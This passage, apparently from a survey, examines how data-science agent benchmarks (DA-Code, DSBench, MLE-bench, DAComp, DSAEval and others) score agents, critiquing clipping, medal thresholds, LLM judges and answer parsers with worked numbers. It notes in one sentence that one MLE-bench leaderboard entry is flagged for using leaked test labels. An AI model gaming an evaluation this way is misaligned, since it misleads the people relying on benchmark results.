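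Clipping can also give a useless agent a positive average. Suppose an agent only guesses, and its unclipped scores vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1 because the test sets are small. Clipping raises the negative scores to zero, so if the scores are normally distributed, the agent's average rises to about 0.04. On a hard benchmark, that could be comparable to a weak agent's real score.

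The upper limit matters more as agents improve. If two agents beat the best known solution, DA-Code gives them the same score, however much one outperforms the other.

Equal gains in score between the baseline and the best result can take very different amounts of work. With a baseline AUC of 0.50 and a best result of 0.90, raising the AUC from 0.60 to 0.64 adds 0.10 to the score, and so does raising it from 0.86 to 0.90. The first improvement might come from including one obvious column, while the second requires matching the best known solution. The AUC is the share of customer pairs ranked in the right order, so the first improvement removes 10% of the remaining misordered pairs and the second removes 29%. Some benchmarks instead use a clipped log-ratio score, which compares results by their ratio.

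### Failed submissions in DSBench

DSBench's 74 modelling tasks use 18 different metrics, so Jing and colleagues also needed a common scale. Theirs is the Relative Performance Gap, or RPG:

RPG = (1/N) × Σ max((pᵢ − bᵢ) / (gᵢ − bᵢ), 0)

For competition i, pᵢ is the agent's result, bᵢ is the baseline and gᵢ is the highest result in the competition. N is the number of competitions. A higher RPG is better, despite the name. Jing and colleagues report it as a percentage.

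The score for a single competition has no upper limit. If the baseline AUC is 0.89, the best human AUC is 0.90 and an agent reaches 0.93, that competition adds 4 to the sum, as much as matching the best human in four competitions.

The baseline is the score of the competition's "original submission file", as the appendix calls it, which appears to be the sample that Kaggle supplies to show the format. For the bicycle-rental competition, the rows printed in the paper predict zero rentals, which is a very low standard. The metric there is the root mean squared error of log(rentals + 1). Suppose half the hours had 20 rentals and half had 300. Predicting zero for every hour gives an error of 4.57, and predicting 79 gives 1.33. If the best entry's error is 0.40, predicting 79 gets (4.57 − 1.33) / (4.57 − 0.40), or 78% of full credit, even though the prediction is the same for busy and quiet hours.

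RPG also combines an agent's ability to produce a valid file within a fixed number of steps with its ability to make good predictions. Jing and colleagues report the first ability separately as the task success rate. They do not explicitly state how RPG counts failed submissions, but a failure presumably adds zero because N covers all the competitions. If so, dividing RPG by the success rate gives the average for the tasks an agent completed.

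| Agent | Competitions completed, of 74 | Success rate | RPG | RPG per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen with GPT-4 | 65 | 87.84% | 45.52 | 51.8 |
| AutoGen with GPT-4o | 53 | 71.62% | 34.74 | 48.5 |
| AutoGen with GPT-4o mini | 17 | 22.97% | 11.24 | 48.9 |
| AutoGen with Llama3-70b | 12 | 16.22% | 7.79 | 48.0 |
| AutoGen with GPT-3.5 | 6 | 8.11% | 6.02 | 74.2 |
| Code Interpreter with GPT-4 | 40 | 54.05% | 26.14 | 48.4 |
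| Code Interpreter with GPT-4o | 33 | 44.59% | 19.87 | 44.6 |

AutoGen is a framework that lets a model run code and revise it over several turns. With AutoGen, GPT-4's RPG is 10.8 points higher than GPT-4o's, but the lead shrinks to 3.3 points when only completed tasks are counted. If GPT-4o had completed as many competitions as GPT-4 while keeping its own average score, its RPG would have been about 42.6, so roughly three quarters of the gap comes from GPT-4o completing fewer competitions. GPT-4o mini's RPG is less than a third of GPT-4o's, although the files it submitted were about as good.

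Each agent completed a different set of competitions, so the last column isn't a clean measure of quality either. GPT-3.5 has the highest figure, but that figure comes from six tasks, which may have been easy. A fair comparison of two agents would use only the competitions that both completed.

The same problem affects the comparison with people. Jing and colleagues ran code that human contestants had posted on Kaggle, and it scored an RPG of 65.02. Some of the code no longer ran, so they kept only the 22 competitions with usable code, which gives people a success rate of 100% by construction. People lead the best agent by 19.5 RPG points overall, but by about 13 when only completed tasks are counted. Even the smaller gap compares different sets of competitions, 22 for people and 65 for the agent.

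Limits on time or steps can have an even larger effect. Shu and colleagues gave each model five turns per task. Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored 61.03 on classification, while its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 18.27. The newer model split its work into so many small operations that it nearly always ran out of turns. Running out of turns is a weakness if users have the same limit, but the low score is poor evidence of how well the model can predict.

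Later DSBench results are hard to compare with the originals. Shu and colleagues converted the benchmark's modelling tasks to their own format and, in 2026, reported a "competition-level accuracy" of 32.38 for Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, and up to 42.41 after training on their data. These figures can't be compared with GPT-4's RPG of 45.52 because both the format and the measure have changed.

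### Medals in MLE-bench

Chan and colleagues avoid averaging metrics by comparing each agent with the people who entered the same Kaggle competition. They place the agent's result on the final leaderboard and award a medal if it ranks high enough. The main score is the percentage of attempts that earn any medal.

| Teams in the competition | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 99 | Top 40% | Top 20% | Top 10% |
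| 100 to 249 | Top 40% | Top 20% | Top 10 teams |
| 250 to 999 | Top 100 teams | Top 50 teams | Top 10 teams, plus 0.2% of the field |
| 1,000 or more | Top 10% | Top 5% | Top 10 teams, plus 0.2% of the field |

Suppose 1,200 teams enter a churn competition. The best team has an AUC of 0.900, the 12th (the last to win gold) has 0.896, and the 120th (the last to win bronze) has 0.889. Under the rules, possible results are graded as follows.

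| Agent's AUC | Score over a baseline of 0.50 | Score over a baseline of 0.78 | Medal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.760 | 0.65 | 0 | None |
| 0.800 | 0.75 | 0.17 | None |
| 0.885 | 0.96 | 0.88 | None |
| 0.890 | 0.98 | 0.92 | Bronze |
| 0.897 | 0.99 | 0.98 | Gold |

A medal shows whether a result would have been competitive, which normalised scores do not. It also reflects difficulty better near the top, where a small gain in AUC can mean passing a hundred teams. But it gives no credit for results below the bronze threshold, so the agent with 0.885 gets nothing, even though the chain would probably find its model useful.

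In the original results, OpenAI's o1-preview, using a program called AIDE that searches over possible solutions, made a valid submission in 82.8% of attempts, beat the median competitor in 29.4% and won a medal in 16.9%. More than half of its attempts were therefore valid but no better than the median, and they counted the same as a crash. Over half of its medals were gold, although gold is the rarest medal in a large human field. This may be because agents can use newer techniques than the original competitors had, an advantage Chan and colleagues acknowledge. Some old competitions may be easy to win with a modern model, while others remain out of reach.

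Ranks can also turn tiny differences into large ones. OpenAI lists three competitions with "crowded" leaderboards, where the top score barely exceeds the median. There, an improvement too small for any user to notice can determine whether an agent gets a gold medal or no medal. A normalised score with a baseline near the median would be just as unstable, because it divides by the tiny gap between the baseline and the top score.

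Small test sets add more noise to comparisons with the thresholds. One blindness-detection competition has 3,662 labelled images, so holding back 10% gives a test set of 366. An accuracy of 80% on that set has a standard error of about two percentage points. Human competitors were scored on a different set of 1,928 images, so an unusually easy or hard sample would affect the agent's score but not the thresholds. Chan and colleagues tried to limit this by checking that sample submissions scored similarly on the old and new test sets, but similar average difficulty doesn't remove the noise from a small sample.

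Medal rates on OpenAI's leaderboard have risen quickly. In October 2024, o1-preview with AIDE had a rate of 17.1%. By February 2026, the highest rate was 77.8%, from Disarray, a system that combines several models, but its entry is flagged for using leaked test labels. The highest rate among entries without that flag was 61.3%, shared by MLEvolve and PiEvolve, which both rely mainly on Gemini 3 Pro. MLEvolve won medals in 80% of attempts at the simplest competitions and 42% at the most complex. OpenAI counted missing runs as failures for some entries, including PiEvolve's, so those rates may be slightly too low.

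Upgini's *MLE-Bench Tabular Leaderboard* ranks agents on the same submissions, restricted to tabular data, by normalised score rather than by medals. Chan and colleagues also use a normalised score in one of their analyses, with the sample submission as 0 and the gold-medal threshold as 1. On that scale a bronze-medal submission scores below 1, whereas the medal rate counts bronze and gold equally.

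### Partial credit next to all-or-nothing scores

DA-Code averages its normalised scores with the 0s and 1s from strict matching. GPT-4 scored 48.4% on machine learning, 30.4% on data wrangling (cleaning and loading data) and 24.6% on exploratory analysis. All seven models tested did best on machine learning. Huang and colleagues suggest that the other kinds of work may be rarer in the models' training data and harder to understand.

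The scoring rules could produce the same pattern by themselves. A table with one wrong cell scores 0, while mediocre predictions might score 0.5. GPT-4's 48.4% could mean that it matched the best solution on about half of the tasks and failed the rest, or that it got about half credit on every task and never matched the best solution. If only a perfect normalised score counted as a success, its success rate could be anywhere from 0% to 48%, which could be well above or well below the 30.4% for data wrangling.

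The effect carries over to the total score. Machine learning makes up a fifth of the tasks but contributes 9.7 of GPT-4's 30.5 points. One of the paper's charts adds to the confusion by counting any score above zero as a success, which requires a perfect match for tables but only some improvement on the baseline for predictions.

The models may really be better at machine learning. Fitting a standard model to a clearly labelled column is a familiar exercise, and the agent doesn't have to guess which of several possible tables the annotator wanted. To test this, a benchmark would need to score both kinds of task by similar rules. It could give tables credit for each correct column, or count predictions as successful only above a threshold such as 0.9. Until a benchmark does this, reporting the two averages separately is more informative than combining them.

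### Scores as training rewards

Automatic grading can be used to train models as well as evaluate them. Shu and colleagues built 6,300 tasks from Kaggle datasets for both purposes. They score the tasks in two ways, although the agent always returns a file of predictions.

In modelling tasks, the agent may use any method, and the grader compares its predictions with the true outcomes. For classification, the score is macro-F1, the average of each class's F1, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). For regression and forecasting, the score is R², clipped to between 0 and 1.

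Predicting the mean of the true values gives a clipped R² of 0, but macro-F1 has no such baseline. In the churn example, predicting that every customer stays gives an F1 of 0.96 for customers who stay and 0 for those who leave, for a macro-F1 of 0.48. An agent that has learned nothing can therefore get almost half marks on classification but none on regression. Full marks on either metric also require perfect predictions, which may be impossible on noisy data, whereas DA-Code sets its maximum at the best result anyone has achieved.

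In instruction-following tasks, the grader compares the agent's predictions with those of a reference program instead of the true labels. In one task, the agent predicts whether survey respondents are extroverts or introverts. The instructions specify which rows to remove, which five columns to use and in what order, how to fill in missing values, and that the model must be a logistic regression with a random seed of 86. An agent that follows them exactly should produce the same predictions as the reference program. It scores 1 if every prediction matches and 0 otherwise, so a model more accurate than the reference would score 0.

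This checks the method only indirectly. Shu and colleagues show a run in which the agent did not set the seed, got different predictions and failed. But some models give the same result whatever the seed, and when each row has only two possible answers, a slightly different procedure may produce identical labels, so an agent that ignored an instruction could still pass.

For training, Shu and colleagues turn both scores into rewards:

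| Agent's output | Instruction-following reward | Modelling reward |
|---|---|---|
| No prediction file | 0 | 0 |
| File that doesn't match the reference | 0.1 | Not applicable |
| File that matches the reference | 1.1 | Not applicable |
| File with metric score d | Not applicable | 0.1 + d |

The extra 0.1 rewards the agent for submitting anything. During reinforcement learning, Qwen3-4B, a small model, attempted each task eight times, and the training made its better-rewarded attempts more likely. If all eight attempts get the same reward, the model learns nothing from comparing them. This would happen often with exact matching alone, because the untrained model passed only 3.6% of the classification tasks of this kind. If every task were equally hard, about three quarters of the groups of eight would contain no match. With the 0.1, attempts that produced a file still score higher than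 those that didn't, and in modelling tasks the metric also gives better files higher scores than worse ones.

Training raised the model's total score on the test tasks from 4.39 to 37.40. Shu and colleagues also scored its predictions on successful modelling attempts only, and that score rose from 54.18 to 62.55. The model learned to predict better, but most of the gain in total score came from completing more tasks. The ability to complete tasks also accounts for much of the difference between agents in DSBench.

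The choice of score also affects which skill a model learns. In another experiment, Shu and colleagues trained the larger Qwen3-32B on examples of successful runs, selected with the same two kinds of score. Its results on classification were:

| Training examples | Exact match with the reference program | Macro-F1 against the truth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.11 | 30.71 |
| Instruction-following only | 40.99 | 22.38 |
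| Modelling only | 11.71 | 45.69 |
| Both | 38.58 | 43.82 |

Training on one kind of task made the model worse at the other. A model that has learned to follow a prescribed method exactly may explore too little when it has to find its own, and one that has learned to maximize accuracy may depart from a method it should follow. Training on both kinds of task kept most of the gains from each.

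## How a language model compares an analysis with a reference or a rubric

Benchmarks differ in how much they leave to an LLM judge. Some use it only to check whether two answers mean the same thing, while others use it to rate a whole analysis, including parts that have no reference answer.

### Equivalence to a known answer

The data-analysis part of *DSBench* leaves the judge little to decide. Its 466 questions come from ModelOff, a financial-modelling competition, and each has one known answer, either a choice from a list or a value to fill in. GPT-4o receives the question, the known answer and the agent's answer, and may output only "True" or "False". The prompt also requires a clear answer, not just a calculation or a breakdown of ideas. It gives no numerical tolerance or rule for units or rounding, so GPT-4o must decide whether "about €412,000" matches €412,300.

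A judge can recognize that a response never chose an option, while a simple text search might record an answer anyway. One question asks how many voters live in the Delta district of an imaginary country, with options from A (113) to I (121). GPT-4o counted the ten postal-style codes assigned to each district instead of the voters. It concluded that all nine districts had ten voters, and ended with the letters A to I, each followed by the name of a district. A program that took the first letter it found would record the answer as A, and would mark it correct if A were right, even though the response plainly never picks a number of voters.

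To test the judge, Jing and colleagues sampled 100 of GPT-3.5's answers and asked people whether GPT-4o's verdicts on them were right. They said all 100 were. But GPT-3.5 gets at most about a fifth of the questions right, so the sample probably contained no more than about 20 correct answers. Even with no errors on those 20, the judge could still reject up to 14% of correct answers, at 95% confidence. By the same calculation, the 80 or so wrong answers show that it could accept up to about 4% of wrong answers. The people were also checking verdicts GPT-4o had already given, which may have made them more inclined to agree.

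The check also covers only one model's way of writing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 6.01% on the benchmark, far below GPT-3.5's 20.39%, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet is generally the stronger model. Reading a sample of its rejected answers would show whether it failed the tasks or the judge rejected correct answers because of how they were presented.

This design removes most grading errors caused by the form of an answer, and it gives full credit for a right answer whatever method the agent used. GPT-4o can't correct a wrong reference, because it sees neither the data nor the agent's code.

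### Matching findings

If a task asks for findings, the judge must also work out which of the agent's statements corresponds to which statement in the reference. Sahu, Puri and colleagues (2024), in *InsightBench*, made sure that the reference was true by planting the findings themselves. They built business datasets that contain known patterns, much as someone might generate the bicycle chain's orders so that regular customers in Turin stop buying after a price rise. The agent explores the data and returns a list of insights. A judge based on Llama 3, an open-weight model, compares these with the planted ones, and the grader keeps the best match for each:

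score = average, over the planted insights, of the highest rating that any of the agent's insights receives against it

If a dataset has three planted insights and the agent's best matches are rated 0.9, 0.6 and 0, the agent scores their average, 0.5. The agent can use any method to find a planted pattern, but it gets no credit for a real pattern that nobody planted. False statements don't lower the score, because the average covers only the planted insights. An agent that lists thirty guesses therefore has more chances to score than one that lists five careful findings.

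*Data Analysis in the Wild* (Hasegawa, Sampat and colleagues, 2026) applies the same scoring method to government data. Six of its datasets came with official reports, whose findings serve as the reference. If a report listed its findings as bullet points, each point became one insight. For reports in continuous prose, Google's NotebookLM proposed ten insights and people checked them. Checking can remove a false insight, but it may not restore an important one that NotebookLM left out. The reports also reflect what officials chose to publish, so an agent may get no credit for finding something true and important in the data.

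Majumder, Surana and colleagues (2024), in *DiscoveryBench*, give the judge a more structured comparison. Many of their tasks come from published research, and the agent must return a hypothesis. A language model breaks this hypothesis and the reference into context (where or for whom the finding holds), variables and relationship. For a single hypothesis, the score is:

score = context match × F1 for the variables × relationship match

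Suppose the reference states that, among returning customers in Turin, orders fall as prices rise. An agent reports that price, weather and orders are related among the same customers. The context matches, which scores 1. The agent named both correct variables and one extra, for an F1 of 0.8. The relationship it reports is compatible with the reference but vaguer, which scores 0.5. The total score is the product, 1 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. If the agent had written about customers in Porto, the context score would be 0, and so would the total.

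Separate verdicts make it easier to see why an answer lost credit, and they prevent a fluent paragraph about the wrong city from scoring well on overall impression. But the agent still has to reach the reference's conclusion. If a different choice of control variables makes the effect of price disappear, an agent that reports this will score badly even if its analysis is sound.

*BLADE* (Gu, Shang and colleagues, 2024) addresses that problem by using the pooled decisions of several experts as its reference. The experts independently analysed the same datasets and research questions. Their decisions cover which variables represent the concepts in the question, how to transform the data and which statistical model to fit. A program can compare transformed columns by their values, while a language model matches variables and statistical models by meaning. The agent gets credit for a decision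 if any expert made it.

If an agent makes ten decisions and eight match the experts' decisions, its precision is 80%, whether the other two were mistakes or good ideas that none of the experts had. Adding experts reduces the number of good decisions that go unrecognised but can't eliminate them, and it also adds any poor decisions the new experts make to the reference.

| Benchmark | What the grader compares | Credit for a valid but unlisted route |
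|---|---|---|
| DSBench | The final answer | Full credit if it leads to the known answer |
| InsightBench | Planted insights with the agent's insights | Full credit if it leads to a planted insight, none for other findings |
| DiscoveryBench | Context, variables and relationship | Full credit if it leads to the reference hypothesis, reduced or none if it leads elsewhere |
| BLADE | Individual analytical decisions | None for a decision that no expert made |

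### A rubric with several paths

A rubric can also accept several methods and score each by its own criteria. *DAComp* (Lei, Meng and colleagues, 2025) has one such rubric for each of 100 open-ended business questions. Each rubric divides the question into requirements and then into sub-requirements. Every sub-requirement has one or more paths, which are sound methods of meeting it, each with its own scored items. The average rubric has about 6 sub-requirements, 13 paths and 22 items. The judge chooses the path that best fits the agent's report and applies only that path's items.

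In one task, the agent compares four sales regions and three market segments over three years, identifies the best combination and recommends where to expand. The question uses the term "penetration" without defining it. Under the rubric, the agent can measure penetration as a segment's share of sales or its share of orders, and profitability as a plain profit margin or one adjusted for risk. Suppose an agent uses the share of sales and the risk-adjusted margin but miscalculates the margin.

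| What the item requires | Points available | Agent's points |
|---|---|---|
| Define and calculate the share of sales | 1 | 1 |
| Match the expected shares, such as 29.72% for consumers in the West | 2 | 2 |
| Draw at least three valid conclusions from them | 1 | 1 |
| Define and calculate the risk-adjusted margin | 1 | 1 |
| Match the expected margins | 2 | 0 |
| Draw at least two insights about risk and return | 1 | 0 |
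| Compare the regions | 3 | 3 |
| Identify the best combinations | 2 | 1 |
| Propose an expansion plan | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 15 | 11 |

The rubric score is the points earned divided by the points available, here 11/15 or 0.73. The agent loses no points for ignoring the share of orders, because the judge doesn't apply that path.

Across the benchmark, items on accuracy carry 66% of the weight, insight 20% and completeness 14%. Accuracy items depend least on the judge's opinion, because the rubric writers had to run each analysis themselves and record the expected numbers, or write out the procedure in pseudo-code if several calculations were acceptable. For many items the judge's job is therefore much like GPT-4o's in DSBench, and a mistake on one item changes the score by only a few points.

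Choosing the wrong path distorts the score more than misjudging a single item, because the judge then applies a whole group of items to a method the agent didn't use. If a judge chose the right path 95% of the time, independently for each of six sub-requirements, about a quarter of reports would have at least one sub-requirement scored on the wrong path.

The paper is unclear about how to score methods that the rubric doesn't list. Its guide for rubric authors warns that an output matching no path gets no points for that part of the task. A later discussion says that the judge should assess an unlisted method on its suitability, execution and interpretation. In the example given there, the task is to find what drives an outcome. The rubric lists regression, but the agent trains a gradient-boosting model and measures how much each variable contributes to the model's predictions. The two passages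 give this agent very different scores.

For the benchmark's 30 data-architecture tasks, the printed prompt allows the judge to credit a method that the rubric doesn't list, up to the maximum for the listed ones. The printed prompt for analysis reports gives the judge one criterion at a time to check the report against and doesn't mention alternatives. Credit for an unlisted method may therefore depend on whether the person who wrote the rubric left room for it.

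Lei and colleagues tested whether their lists were complete by sampling reports from five language models, and confirmed that the listed paths covered every method the reports used. This is good evidence that current models rarely lose credit unfairly, but the test can't cover methods that only a better agent would think of.

### Better, same or worse

It is hard to write a checklist for how readable a report is or how deep its analysis goes. For these qualities and for the charts, Lei and colleagues have the judge compare the agent's report with five baseline reports, which they made by combining the outputs of several language models. G, S and B are the numbers of comparisons in which the agent's report is better (good), the same or worse (bad):

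score = max(0, G − B) / (G + S + B)

With three better, one the same and one worse, the score is (3 − 1) / 5 = 0.4. Other combinations give:

| Better | Same | Worse | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

A report that ties with all five baselines scores 0, the same as one that loses to all five. The measure is useful for ranking agents that beat the baselines, but it can't distinguish between those that don't. Qwen3-8B, a small model, scored 0.00 for analytical depth, which only shows that it never won more comparisons than it lost.

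Clipping negative results to zero raises the average, as it does for normalised scores. If a report is exactly as good as the baselines but the judge outputs "better" or "worse" at random, the average score is about 0.19 instead of 0.

A small bias in the judge's ratings can have a large effect on the score. The judge rates readability and depth from −10 (much worse than the baseline) to 10 (much better). If any positive rating counts as "better", a judge that gives every report one point too many would turn five ties into five wins and raise the score from 0 to 1. Presentation could easily add that point, because up to four of the ten points for readability reward conveying the main ideas quickly, with Markdown and bold type as examples. Avoiding wordiness and repetition is worth only one point.

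The final score is 0.6 × the rubric score + 0.4 × the comparison score. The agent with 0.73 on the rubric and 0.4 on the comparisons gets 0.60. If it had tied with all the baselines, it would get 0.44, or 0.60 with a perfect rubric score. When Lei and colleagues raised the rubric's weight from 0.5 to 0.9, the ranking of five agents stayed the same, but DeepSeek-V3.1's score rose from 26.86 to 43.54 (out of 100). The ranking appears fairly robust to the choice of weight, but the scores mean little unless the weight is known.

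### Ratings for reasoning, code and result

*DSAEval* (2026) gives its judges still more discretion. It has 641 problems, whose reference solutions GPT-5 and Grok-4 extracted from textbooks and popular Kaggle notebooks before experts checked them. A judge sees the reference along with the agent's code and report, and rates three things from 0 to 10:

score = 0.3 × reasoning + 0.3 × code + 0.4 × result

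An agent can therefore score 6 with perfect reasoning and code but a worthless result, and 4 with a perfect result but worthless reasoning and code. The judge also records whether the report's claims match what the code produced, which would expose invented numbers. This check isn't part of the formula, so an inconsistency lowers the score only if the judge also lowers one of the three ratings.

The prompt describes the reference as only one possible solution and instructs the judge to accept equally valid alternatives. It reserves scores of 9 or 10 for results much better than the reference. A correct result of the same quality as the reference should get 5 or 6, so its total cannot exceed 8.4 even with perfect reasoning and code.

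The three verdicts printed in the paper show how much the results of this freedom can vary. The last column applies the formula to the judge's ratings.

| Task | Reasoning | Code | Result | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate the sentiment of social media posts | 8 | 8 | 7 | 7.6 |
| Load and count images of footwear | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9.0 |
| Forecast a wind turbine's output | 4 | 6 | 2 | 3.8 |

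In the sentiment task, the agent had to clean the posts, including reducing words to their stems, and then score them with VADER, a tool that rates how positive or negative a text is. The reference appears to have scored the cleaned text, in which "Traffic was terrible this morning" had become "traffic terribl morn", which VADER rated as neutral. The agent scored the original posts and got a negative rating for that sentence. Overall, it found 63.7% of posts positive, against 47.8% in the reference. The judge attributed the gap to a difference in method and still gave the result a 7. Strict matching would have failed the agent's answer, even though it was arguably better than the reference.

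The footwear verdict is too generous by the prompt's scale. The judge noted that the agent's counts exactly matched the reference, which should have earned the result a 5 or 6, but gave it a 9. With a 6, the weighted score would have been 7.8. The best agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5, averaged 8.16. If judges often ignore the scale, an average that high could mean either that the agent outdid the references or that it only matched them.

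The question in the forecasting task contradicts itself. The agent must train a model on the first 5,000 observations and test it on "the next 15", but the question gives the positions of those 15 as 1,000 to 1,014, which lie inside the training data. The agent used the stated positions and reported an average error of 77%, against 2.6% in the reference. The judge wrote that the agent had reported figures its code had not produced, and then that the code had calculated them correctly. It mentioned a problem with the data or the test set as a possible cause, but did not identify the contradiction in the question. The judge was allowed to accept other methods, but this did not help because it treated the reference's numbers as correct.

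Each final score is the average of two judges' scores, which reduces the effect of one unusually strict or lenient judge but doesn't help if both rely on the same faulty reference. The paper is inconsistent about which models were the judges. According to its experimental section, they were Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1, and neither was among the agents tested. An appendix lists Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.2 instead. GPT-5.2 was one of the agents tested and ranked second, so if the appendix is right, one of the judges was grading its own outputs.

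### Programs first, then a judge

Some benchmarks reduce the judge's influence by using a program for everything a program can check. DAComp uses a judge for its open-ended questions but compares tables automatically in its 80 tasks on building and changing data pipelines. *DSAgentBench* (Rahman, Islam and colleagues, 2026) combines a judge and automatic checks within a single task. Its 275 tasks have agents do data science on a full desktop computer, and each task has its own Python evaluator. For a correlation, the evaluator checks that the output file exists and that the coefficient is within 0.01 of the expected value. For a classification model, it may require an accuracy or F1 of at least 0.7.

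About 10% of the tasks also use a judge. For a chart, the evaluator first checks the axis labels, title, legend and data. It uses GPT-4o only if these are right, to assess the chart's quality and whether it fits the task. Each task gets a score from 0 to 1 and counts as a success at 0.95 or above.

Requiring an output to pass both the program and the judge makes false positives rarer but false negatives more common. Suppose the program accepts 95% of good charts and 20% of bad ones, and the judge accepts 90% of good charts and 10% of bad ones. If their errors are independent, 2% of bad charts and 85.5% of good ones pass both. The judge can't correct the program's false negatives, because charts the program rejects never reach it.

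Rahman and colleagues use Gemini 2.5 Pro instead of GPT-4o to judge GPT-4o's charts. This prevents GPT-4o from favouring itself, but it also gives GPT-4o a different judge from every other agent. The effect on the results should be small, because only 10% of tasks use a judge. If a judge accepted ten percentage points more of an agent's outputs on those tasks, the agent's success rate would rise by one point. GPT-4o leads Gemini 2.5 Pro by 3.7 points, so differences between judges are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

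### Four models vote on a chart

In their 211 sets of questions about government data, Hasegawa and colleagues require text answers to match the reference exactly but use language models to judge charts. The judges are GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each receives the agent's chart and the reference chart, along with the code that drew them, and decides whether the charts are equivalent. The agent's chart counts as correct if at least three of the four judges accept it.

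Such a vote can remove one model's occasional mistakes, but it works less well when the models make the same mistakes. Suppose each model accepts 90% of correct charts and 20% of wrong ones.

| How the models' errors are related | Correct charts accepted | Wrong charts accepted |
|---|---|---|
| A single model, no vote | 90% | 20% |
| All four err independently | 94.8% | 2.7% |
| Models from the same company always agree | 81% | 4% |
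| All four always agree | 90% | 20% |

If the judges' errors are independent, the vote does better than a single model on both counts. But two judges are from OpenAI and two are from Google. If models from the same company always agreed, a chart would need both companies' models to accept it to get three votes, and the vote would reject more correct charts than a single model does. Real judges probably fall between these two cases. A panel of models from four companies would be safer, though models from different companies can also make the same mistakes.

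Two of the four judges, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, are also among the models the benchmark tests. A chart needs three votes to pass, so neither model can pass its own chart alone, but it can provide the third vote. All four judges use the same reference chart. If the reference shows sales by the shop's city, they will probably all reject a good chart of sales by the customer's city.

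## Experiments that grade the same outputs in several ways

An agent's score depends on both the agent and the grader, and a leaderboard shows only their combined effect. A researcher can separate the two effects by saving the agent's outputs and grading the same files with different graders. If one grading program accepts 40 of 100 saved sales tables and another accepts 55, the 15-point difference comes entirely from the graders, because the tables are the same.

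Running the agent again for each grader would mix differences between graders with chance differences between runs. Zheng and Hsu ran one agent twice on 153 tasks, with slightly different follow-up prompts, and graded both runs by the same rules. The agent passed 70 tasks in the first run and 71 in the second, but only 55 tasks in both. It passed another 31 in only one of the runs. When 31 results can switch either way by chance, the total will typically shift by five or six tasks. Two of the graders in the study differ by only eight tasks, so an experiment that used new outputs for each grader could easily have missed or exaggerated that difference.

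Running two graders on the same outputs shows how much they disagree but not which one is wrong, so Zheng and Hsu also had a person label every task.

### One agent under three automated graders

Zheng and Hsu used 153 of the 251 questions about data files in QRData, choosing those whose reference answer is a single number. Their agent was LAMBDA, an open-source system in which one language model writes and runs code and another suggests corrections when the code fails. Its designers built it for conversation, so it ends each turn by suggesting what the user might do next.

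That habit makes the answer hard to find. The simpler of the study's two parsers takes the last number in the text. On a question whose answer was a proportion of 0.20, it returned 2, a step number from a list in the agent's prose. On another question, it returned 0.05, a significance level, instead of 0.844.

The other parser splits the output into blocks and scores each by how many words it shares with the question, with a bonus for phrases such as "the answer is". It then extracts the numbers from the highest-scoring block, leaving out line numbers and the like. If one to three numbers remain, it passes them all to the grader.

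The strict grader accepts an output if the candidate nearest to the reference is within 2% of it. When the strict grader rejects an output, GPT-4o mini reads the whole text, extracts the number that seems to be the agent's answer, and accepts it if it is within 3% of the reference. An output passes the lenient grade if either step accepts it. The human annotator read all 153 transcripts and also allowed an error of up to 3%.

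| Grader | Correct answers accepted, of 72 | Recall | Wrong answers accepted, of 81 | Agent's apparent accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict, last-number parser | 19 | 26% | 0 | 12.4% |
| Strict, keyword parser | 62 | 86% | 0 | 40.5% |
| Lenient | 70 | 97% | 0 | 45.8% |
| Human annotator | 72 | | | 47.1% |

The agent gets nearly half of the tasks right, but the top row alone suggests that it fails seven in eight. The better parser recovers 43 of the 53 correct answers that the simple one missed, and the language model recovers another 8. So most of the grading error came from the code that looks for a number, and an ordinary program could fix it.

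One of these figures is less reliable than the rest. In the paper's text, the gap between strict and lenient grading with the simple parser is 0.7 points, or about one task, which doesn't fit counts of 19 and 70.

The keyword parser can still fail on an easy task. One question asked for the probability that a loan in the file belonged to someone with a mortgage or their own home. The agent correctly answered 0.61 in both its code output and its prose, but it also printed the first five rows of a table with 55 columns. The parser selected the block containing the code and extracted a 2 from the instruction to round to two decimal places. GPT-4o mini found the 0.61. In the agent's other run, the parser selected the right block and the strict grader accepted the same answer.

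None of the graders accepted any of the 81 wrong answers, but with a sample that size, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as 3.6%, at 95% confidence.

### Follow-up prompts change the output

When the pipeline found no number, or more than three candidates, it also prompted the agent to reply with a single number and no explanation, up to twice per task. It sent at least one such prompt on 98 of the 153 tasks, and 94 of these ended with an answer it could grade. Zheng and Hsu then worked out how the text from before the first follow-up would have scored.

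| Tasks passed, of 153 | Strict, keyword parser | Lenient | Added by the lenient grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any follow-up | 17 | 25 | 8 |
| After the follow-ups | 62 | 70 | 8 |
| Added by the follow-ups | 45 | 45 | |

The lenient grader adds 8 passes in each row, and the follow-ups add 45 in each column, more than five times as many.

Zheng and Hsu report the top row as a drop in recall, to 24% for the strict grader and 35% for the lenient one. This is misleading because the human labels describe the final outputs. If the agent had no answer before the follow-up and a correct one after it, the grader's justified rejection of the earlier output counts as a false negative.

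They believe that the agent already has the answer and that the follow-up mainly reminds it of the answer format. As evidence, they report that repeating the original question in the follow-up made no difference to the results. But one of their own examples suggests otherwise. Asked for the event rate of a Poisson distribution, the agent loaded the file, displayed a few rows and asked which column to use. It calculated the rate, 4.4, only after the first follow-up, and gave it without a list of suggestions only after the second.

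This may be the usual pattern. In the earlier text of the 94 recovered tasks, GPT-4o mini found a correct answer in 8, a wrong one in 8, and no answer in 78. Some of the 78 may have contained an answer that it missed. The graders were right to reject those that contained no answer, and these tasks passed later because the agent had extra turns.

Whether the score with or without follow-ups is more useful depends on how the agent is used. If a chat assistant replied with a question, the bicycle chain's manager would ask again, but nobody is there to do so when a report runs overnight. A benchmark that allows follow-ups should allow the same number for every agent and also publish the score without them.

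### Limits of the human check

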